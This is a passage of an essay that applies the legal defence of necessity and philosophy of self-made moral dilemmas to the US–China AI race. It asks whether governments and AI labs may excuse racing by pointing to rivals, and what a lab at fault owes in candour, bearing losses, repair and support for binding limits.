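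The commission kept necessity narrow because states have abused it. When Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914, its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. The usual reason for excusing people under duress is that fear can overcome them, and this doesn't apply to governments. States also put pressure on each other all the time, so a defense that covered ordinary pressure would release them from most of their obligations.

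No treaty forbids countries from building powerful AI, so neither the United States nor China has needed this defense. Article 25 applies to the AI race only by analogy.

### Hungary and the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to dam the Danube and build power plants on it. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and the river's wildlife, and it later pleaded necessity. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), applying an earlier draft of article 25. The judges found that the dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The two countries were also still negotiating, and the talks might have changed the project.

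The judges added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity anyway, because it had "helped, by act or omission" to bring about the situation. Hungary had asked in 1983 for the work to go more slowly, asked in 1989 for it to go faster, and stopped it three months later. The judges did not specify how large a contribution had to be, or whether Hungary had to be at fault.

### One crisis, two answers

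Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001. Unemployment reached almost 25 percent, and people died in riots. An emergency law then stopped gas companies from calculating their prices in dollars, although Argentina had promised foreign investors that they could. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, brought claims under the same treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity against both.

The CMS arbitrators rejected the plea in 2005. They traced the crisis back to the 1980s. Without asking whether any minister had been careless, they concluded that government policies had contributed significantly to it, although foreign shocks had made it worse.

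A year later the LG&E arbitrators accepted the plea for the period from December 2001 to April 2003. They relied mainly on an emergency clause in the treaty, but thought article 25 supported the same result. They wrote in their decision, published by ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, that the defense disappears "if there is fault by the State", but found that the investors had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis.

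| Decision | Contribution that defeats the plea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) | Helping to bring the situation about, with no stated minimum | Hungary loses |
| *CMS* (2005) | A substantial contribution, with no inquiry into fault | Argentina loses |
| *LG&E* (2006) | Apparently a contribution involving fault, which the other side must prove | Argentina wins for almost 17 months |

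*International Investment Law and the Host State's Power to Handle Economic Crises* criticizes the LG&E arbitrators for getting the burden of proof wrong. The criticism seems right, since the commission itself thought that a state pleading necessity must prove it, partly because often only that state knows the facts.

In a third case over the crisis, a review committee annulled a decision against Argentina. The arbitrators had relied on an economist's opinion that the country's own misguided policies had deepened the crisis. The committee objected that a policy can worsen a crisis without legally counting as a contribution to it, and that the arbitrators should first have decided what "contribution" means. If it requires fault, they also had to decide whether negligence is enough. Robinson raised the same kind of question about the camper, and a critic of American or Chinese AI policy has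 to answer it too.

### How defense can start a race

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, two states create an emergency that neither wants. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbor sees a threat and arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. In a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can find them in a rival's.

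Suppose two countries each value an outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if it alone holds back. These numbers are invented, and they make mutual restraint the best outcome for both countries. Let *p* be the chance that the other country will hold back. Holding back is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so a country should hold back only if *p* is more than one half. If speeches about winning convince each country that the other will probably race, both will race, and so both predictions will come true.

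If one preference changes, so that racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, then racing is worth 2 + 2*p* and holding back 1 + 2*p*. A country then does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, so speeches would make no difference. Much of the disagreement about China and the United States is about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

### The missile gap

Fear can start an arms race even when the threat is mostly imaginary. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number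 was about four.

The United States was well ahead, but it went on to build 1,000 missiles of one type, the Minuteman. The Soviet Union built up its own force and had roughly caught up by the end of the decade. Khrushchev's bluff helped to create the false alarm, so the Americans who repeated it are not solely to blame. But a plea based on the missile gap would have failed under article 25 regardless of who had contributed, because the state has to establish the peril objectively.

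The comparison with AI is only partly fair. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, so Amodei's estimate that they trail American ones by 6 to 12 months can't be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But the race excuse depends on what China would do with a lead and whether it would refuse to slow down if the United States did, and those claims are much harder to check.

### What each side has done

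Both governments have taken steps that the other could read as a threat.

| Date | Country | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | China | Publishes "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan that includes making more of its own chips |
| July 2017 | China | Publishes a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them |
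| October 2023 | United States | Tightens those restrictions |
| April 2025 | China | Xi Jinping calls for self-reliance in AI, including chips and software |
| July 2025 | United States | Publishes an AI plan called "Winning the Race" |
| November 2026 | United States | Requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the last step. The rule closes a gap in the earlier rules, which let Chinese companies use chips abroad that they were not allowed to import.

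American officials defended the controls as a way to keep advanced chips from China's military. But three weeks before the first controls, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. A Chinese official who read both statements could reasonably conclude that the aim was to hold the whole country back.

China was already seeking self-reliance in its plans of 2015 and 2017, before the controls. The controls gave Chinese companies a strong new reason to buy local chips, but they have also slowed some of those companies down. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. So the controls may have made China more determined to race but less able to, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

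Under the CMS arbitrators' standard, both countries would probably lose the plea on this record, because each has contributed substantially to a race that it blames on the other. Under the LG&E arbitrators' approach, a critic would also have to prove fault, which is much harder when a government acted out of sincere fear. The stricter CMS standard would be unfair to individuals, but it makes more sense for governments, which judge their own emergencies and have departments to work out how a rival will react.

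### Would they race anyway?

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that talk of a race helps bring one about by creating a security dilemma. They also think such talk makes AI less safe, and quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They add that labs that neglect safety can use the race as an excuse.

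Their second argument is that a leader's progress speeds up its rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept its methods secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. If this is typical, the United States contributes to the race by developing AI faster, whatever its officials say.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that no lead will last long. They consider the main exception, an AI that keeps extending its lead by improving itself, but doubt that progress would compound this way. This is the weakest part of their case. Anthropic already plans for models that automate AI research, and if such a model would give its owner a lasting lead, the fear of coming second has some basis.

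There is also plenty of evidence that the two countries would be rivals without AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes the background to Donald Trump's May visit to Beijing. US prosecutors had just charged a Californian mayor with acting as an illegal Chinese agent, Chinese companies were reportedly negotiating secret arms sales to Iran, and Xi warned Trump about Taiwan. According to To Vima, Xi wants a stable relationship in which Washington does not impede China's rise, while Trump mainly wants better access to China's market.

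This evidence shows that the rivalry is real, but countries can be rivals without racing carelessly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, then limited their missiles in 1972, all while they remained enemies. As with a lab whose race would have happened anyway, each government may have made this race faster or less careful without being its only cause. China would probably compete with the United States regardless, but that doesn't mean it would refuse any limit, and officials who claim it would should have tried to find out.

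### The hotline

The United States and China have begun to cooperate. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Xi listed AI among the areas for cooperation and warned against "a vicious cycle of mutual retaliation". In the trade deal that followed, China agreed to drop its export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

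On 25 September 2026, less than three weeks after Bessent's remark, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese one keeps "AI". Officials had also discussed warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

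A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it would not limit how fast either country builds AI. It also depends on leaders who see the danger differently. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears about AI, while Xi said it must stay under human control.

Even so, the talks weaken any plea of necessity. Article 25 allows the plea only when a state has no other way to protect itself, and the commission counts cooperation with other states as another way. Hungary lost partly because it walked away while negotiations were ongoing. A government that hasn't yet asked its rival for a limit on dangerous training has a weak case that racing is the only option. If it asks and the rival refuses, its plea becomes much stronger.

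### Can a lab borrow its government's plea?

American labs often appeal to the national interest as well as their own, as Amodei does when he warns against letting authoritarian states build AI first. A lab can share its government's justification but not its excuse, because excuses are personal. So the lab would have to show that an American lead is the lesser evil.

A borrowed justification also covers only what the country needs, because under article 25 anything beyond what is strictly necessary stays wrongful. The need to stay ahead of China might justify training a model to defend American networks. It is a much weaker justification for releasing a chatbot a month before an American competitor does, and most of the pressure the labs describe comes from such competitors.

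If the government loses its plea because it helped cause the race, a lab relying on that plea loses it too. The lab can still argue for itself that a careless Chinese developer would endanger the public, whoever provoked the race, but then the lab's own contribution matters. Arbel and Tokson recount Anthropic's report that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic was the victim, and it would be unfair to call this prior fault. But a lab that knows its models are helping Chinese companies catch up must count that help when it claims that its next model will keep China behind.

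### Does lobbying about China count?

A company that persuades its government to race and then uses the race as an excuse is like an IG Farben director pleading an order he helped bring about. Lobbying can therefore count as contributing to the race, but only if it had some effect. Because warning a government about a real threat is not wrong, lobbying is prior fault only if the company was careless or dishonest about the danger.

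The effect of the race argument on policy is hard to prove. In 2025 the technology industry asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a trade association, who called the ban "important in the race against China". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, so the argument did little for it. In the same year OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese companies could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Four months later the government published "Winning the Race". But the government had received more than 10,000 comments, and most officials already saw AI as a race.

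It also matters what a lab lobbies for. Arguing for weaker safety rules because of China adds directly to the danger that the race excuse is about. Export controls are harder to judge. Amodei supports them together with talks on safety, and he has welcomed the hotline. He could be right that a country bargains better when it is ahead, but the controls also give China a reason to doubt that the talks are sincere. If the talks fail, a lab that pressed for the controls can't claim it had no part in China's distrust.

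Investors also hear that China is catching up, and The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that this claim makes the next round of funding "feel patriotic". The claim may still be true, but the prospect of funding gives the labs a reason to believe it too easily. The US Air Force had a similar reason when it produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, because it stood to receive many of the American missiles.

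## What does a person owe in a dilemma of their own making?

A government or lab that can no longer excuse its past actions still has to decide what to do next. Philosophers have studied this problem in simpler cases. Suppose a violinist agrees to play at two weddings on the same afternoon. She knows the times clash, but she wants both deposits and hopes one couple will cancel. Neither does, so whatever she does, she will break a promise.

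### Trapped by an earlier wrong

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas distinguished two ways a person might be unable to avoid doing wrong. They are trapped absolutely if they did nothing wrong to get into the situation, and trapped only in a qualified sense if an earlier fault of theirs led to it. In a review of M. V. Dougherty's *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*, Mann explains that Aquinas thought nobody is ever trapped absolutely. This belief protected his moral theory, which has many basic rules, from the charge that the rules contradict each other.

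Aquinas's examples are easier to escape than the violinist's predicament. In *Question Seventeen* of his disputed questions on truth, a man has a duty to give money to the poor but wants to do it to show off. He sins if he gives for that reason and fails in his duty if he gives nothing, but he can drop the bad motive. *Whether wicked men sin in administering the sacraments*, an article from Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, describes a priest whose job requires him to give the sacraments. He would sin by giving them in a state of serious sin, but he can repent first. In an emergency where even a layman could baptize, Aquinas also allows the priest to baptize without sinning, because he is simply helping someone in need.

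The violinist can't escape her dilemma by changing her motives, because even if she sincerely repents of her greed, she still has two weddings at three o'clock. Mann reports that Dougherty found no answer in Aquinas to whether every such dilemma has a permissible way out, although Aquinas's later followers thought it did. One hard case is the biblical Jephthah, who vowed to sacrifice the first creature he saw when he came home from a victory, and then saw his daughter. Aquinas implied in one article that Jephthah should break the vow, but wrote in the next that people must keep every vow.

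In the 1970s the philosopher Alan Donagan defended a secular version of Aquinas's view. He thought that moral rules, when stated with all their conditions, never conflict unless someone has already broken one. On his view, the violinist's predicament is her own fault and doesn't show a flaw in the rules about promises. Donagan would tell her to choose the lesser evil, but she would still wrong the couple she lets down. Other philosophers think she must have some right option left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* quotes Thomas Hill's view that people are often guilty but must still "act rightly from that point on".

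Donagan and Hill would probably both tell her to go to the wedding where her absence would do more damage. They disagree about whether the other couple can complain about that choice or only about the double booking. Hill's view, that they can complain only about the double booking, seems better here. Telling her that both choices are wrong doesn't help her decide, and the couple's real grievance is that she took their deposit when she knew she might not come.

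### Regret, remorse and repair

Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that a duty can survive when a stronger one outweighs it. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason may still rightly feel bad about it. Philosophers call this moral residue, meaning the guilt, regret or duty of repair that remains after someone takes the best option still open. The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus used it to argue that moral dilemmas are real. 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (7)* paraphrases her as saying that if you choose one duty and later regret neglecting the other, your regret shows that the other was a genuine duty too.

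Marcus didn't think this made morality incoherent. She compared it to a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules clash if one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, but a lucky shuffle could prevent any clash. People have some control over whether their obligations conflict, so Marcus thought we have a duty to arrange our lives and institutions to make such conflicts as rare as possible. The violinist neglected this duty when she took the second booking, but she can still fulfil it next season.

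McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, replied that bad feelings don't prove that anyone did wrong. Regret makes sense whenever something good is lost. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anesthetic will regret the soldier's pain, even though she did the right thing. Remorse, unlike regret, includes the belief that one has done wrong. McConnell argued that if we assume everyone in a dilemma should feel remorse, we assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

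Johnson, in a master's thesis at McMaster University, accuses McConnell of the same mistake. McConnell accepts that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do the impossible. Together these principles rule out dilemmas from the start. The accusation is fair, but it doesn't favor either side, because someone who begins with Marcus's reading of regret assumes just as much.

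Whichever side of this dispute is right, the violinist should feel remorse for taking the second booking and regret about the couple she disappoints. McConnell set aside predicaments that people create by doing wrong, and his objection to remorse doesn't apply to her because she did do something wrong.

Even blameless people can owe some repair. W. D. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a small promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person who relied on the promise. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and naturally feels worse than a bystander would, a feeling Williams called agent-regret. As Sussman (2014) explains, only the person who did the act can properly feel agent-regret, but it doesn't imply that the person was at fault.

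Fives (2024) objects that Williams still has to explain why we should regret not acting on a reason when we acted on a better one. This is a good objection about many kinds of reasons. If I rightly choose the train over the bus, I needn't regret not taking the bus. But a promise gives a particular person a claim, and that person keeps it even if the promise-breaker had a good reason for breaking the promise. The violinist owes the second couple their money back even if she chose the right wedding.

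### Professor Procrastinate

So far we have assumed that the violinist will do whatever she decides to do. In 1986, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter asked what happens when someone can't be trusted to follow through. In their example, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, which would let the editor ask the next-best reviewer.

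Actualists think he should decline, because of what he would do if he accepted. Possibilists think he should accept, because he could write the review and his laziness is no excuse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, the debate is about how a person's own free actions affect their obligations. Both sides can agree that he should take other people's likely behavior into account.

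Both views have an awkward consequence. If Procrastinate follows the possibilists' advice and accepts, the book gets no review. But actualism seems too lenient. Timmerman and Cohen object that it lets people avoid taking on moral obligations. A man who knows he would lose his temper with his sick mother could cite that as a reason not to visit her. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that Procrastinate still does something wrong, since he ought to accept and write. On their view, he should decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted.

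Procrastinate may also be unsure what he will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his review would be worth 10, the other reviewer's 6 and no review 0. If he has a 50 percent chance of finishing, accepting is worth 5 on average, which is less than 6, so he should decline. He should accept only if the chance is above 60 percent. *Probabilism* develops this approach as an alternative to both views for people who believe the future is open.

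More practically, he could accept and ask the editor to give the book to someone else if he hasn't sent a draft within a month. An actualist should welcome this because it changes what will happen, and a possibilist has little reason to object. People who know their own weaknesses have a good reason to let others hold them to their commitments.

### Why fault raises the price

By the day of the weddings, perhaps the violinist ought to play at one of them, although she is still to blame for the double booking. Similarly, a defendant can keep a legal defense and still answer for the earlier act. But the violinist's fault also affects how much she has to give up now.

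Suppose a replacement would cost £900 and her fee was £500. If the clash happened because her agent wrote down the wrong date, she should return the fee and help find a replacement, but it would be harsh to expect her to pay the other £400. If she knowingly took both bookings, she should pay that too.

The same is true of physical danger. A driver's brakes fail on a hill, and he will break a pedestrian's leg unless he steers into a wall and breaks his own. If the brakes failed without warning, people might disagree about whether he has to take the injury himself. If he knew they were faulty and drove anyway, he clearly does. But there is a limit to the harm he must accept, and he doesn't have to kill himself to save someone from a sprained ankle. Germany's rule on excusing necessity reflects a similar idea about prior fault.

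A driver's fault in creating a dilemma doesn't change what is best for everyone else. If steering left would kill two strangers and steering right would kill one, he should steer right, regardless of who neglected the brakes. Prior fault is a reason for the person responsible to bear more of the harm, but it doesn't justify putting any of it on bystanders.

### A lab that believes it can't stop

Suppose that a lab's founders were at fault for entering the AI race, and that the lab sincerely believes the public would be less safe if it stopped. If the belief is true, the lab may carry on, and perhaps it should, but the founders are still to blame for entering.

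But a sincere belief can be blameworthy. In *Whether the will is good when it abides by erring reason*, another article from the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that a mistake doesn't excuse a person who made it by neglecting to learn something he ought to know. Such a person does wrong whether he follows his conscience or ignores it, but he can escape by correcting the mistake. A lab that has never seriously tested its belief about stopping is in a similar position. It should ask people with no stake in the answer whether that belief is true, and give them the information they need to judge it. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes not knowing the right thing to do from having no right thing to do, and the labs' difficulty looks much more like the first.

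Even if the lab is right that stopping would make things worse, it may have better options than full speed. In the earlier example, the lab's training run had a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, against 5 percent for the rival's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slower run with more testing would still keep the rival out and has only a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe, but would cost the lab $3 billion in sales. The lab should then choose the slower run and lose the money.

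A lab can treat a rival's carelessness as a fact about the world, but Procrastinate's case limits how it can use its own expected carelessness as a reason. Suppose a lab argues that it must stay in the lead because it would start skipping safety tests if it fell behind. A possibilist would reply that it could fall behind and keep testing. An actualist would accept the prediction, but a lab that expects to skip tests when it is behind can hardly claim that the public is safer with it in the race.

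The founders' original decision may have had the same structure. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the general pattern, in which doing something well is best, not doing it is second best, and doing it badly is worst, but the person would in fact do it badly. For a founder, the best option might have been to start a lab and keep it careful, the second best to stay out, and the worst to start one that later gave in to competition. If he was predictably going to give in, an actualist would say he should have stayed out. A possibilist could approve of his entering but would blame him for giving in. He can't defend everything he did on either view by pointing out that he could have stayed careful.

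### Five duties

What would a lab at fault owe if it carried on? The violinist's obligations suggest five candidates.

| Duty | The violinist | The lab | A clear breach by the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candor | Admits that she took two bookings | Explains how its own work has sped up rivals | Blames rivals for the pace and leaves out its own part |
| Bearing losses | Pays extra for a replacement | Accepts later releases and lower revenue to reduce risk | Drops a safety test to launch before a competitor |
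| Repair | Returns the fee and compensates the couple | Pays for safety research and public defenses that anyone can use | Pays only for work that helps sell its models |
| Binding limits | Lets someone else manage her bookings | Supports enforceable rules that cover itself and its rivals | Asks for rules in public and lobbies against them in private |
| No profit from the predicament | Doesn't choose the wedding with the higher fee | Doesn't use the danger to win favors | Asks for weaker safety rules because of the race |

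Candor is the easiest of these, but labs have shown little of it. Even Anthropic's safety policy doesn't require the company to estimate how much its own work has sped up its rivals. Musk's admission about OpenAI was more candid, though he made it while running another AI company.

If the lab is right that it protects the public, it shouldn't take on losses that would leave it unable to do so, just as the violinist shouldn't sell her violin to pay the second couple if that means missing the first wedding too. Anthropic's delay in training its next model is the kind of loss the lab's duty does require. Because this limit on the duty to bear losses is there to preserve the lab's ability to do useful work, it doesn't protect the founders' fortunes. A founder could give away most of his shares without making the lab less able to test its models.

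The duty of repair is harder to meet when the harm can't be compensated. The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, because breaking them does harm that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. A catastrophe that killed many people would do this kind of harm. Since a lab can't compensate the dead the way the violinist can compensate a couple after the wedding, most of its repair has to come beforehand, as spending on making a disaster less likely.

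For a lab, supporting binding limits is like Procrastinate's arrangement with his editor. If its leaders know that competition might weaken their judgment, they have reason to want a regulator who can refuse them permission. Amodei wants the law to impose one such limit, a waiting period on labs' own use of new models. Marcus's duty to avoid future conflicts also supports binding limits, since a rule that bound every lab would mean each had to choose between safety and survival less often.

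The last duty concerns motive as well as money. A lab might carry out the same training run to protect the public or to beat its competitors. If it wants to beat them, it can change its aim without giving up the run, just as Aquinas's almsgiver can change his motive and still give alms. Outsiders can't observe a motive, but they can watch what the lab does when protecting the public would mean losing the lead.

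### Are the duties too vague?

A skeptic could object that none of this gives a lab practical guidance, such as how much revenue to give up or how much repair is enough. If nobody can say, the lab can do whatever suits it and claim that it has done its duty.

The objection is weakest against the duties of candor and binding limits. Anyone can check whether a lab has published an account of its effect on rivals, and a company that lobbies against rules it has publicly asked for is plainly in breach. The duties concerning losses and repair are vaguer, but a lab that does nothing still fails them, just as a rich person who gives nothing to charity gives too little, even though nobody can calculate the right amount.

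That answer still leaves a wide range of possible amounts, and a lab that decides for itself how much it owes will tend to choose a low one. To counter this, the lab could commit in advance to spending a fixed share of revenue on public safety work and to a minimum testing period before each release, and let outsiders check that it keeps both commitments. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but once they are public, critics can argue about whether they are too low, which is much better than arguing about whether the lab means well.

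Another objection, which is largely correct, is that a blameless lab would owe most of these things too. Ross's promise-breaker did nothing wrong and still had something to make up for, and any company that does dangerous work should be honest about it. Critics can therefore ask a lab for candor or support for binding rules without first proving what its founder was thinking in 2015. Prior fault matters most for losses and repair, where it can make two labs that run the same risks today owe different amounts. If OpenAI's founders entered the race carelessly and Anthropic's had good reasons to enter, OpenAI should bear more of the burden of making it safer. But if scaling up GPT-3 was reckless, the people who led that work and went on to found Anthropic owe part of OpenAI's share.
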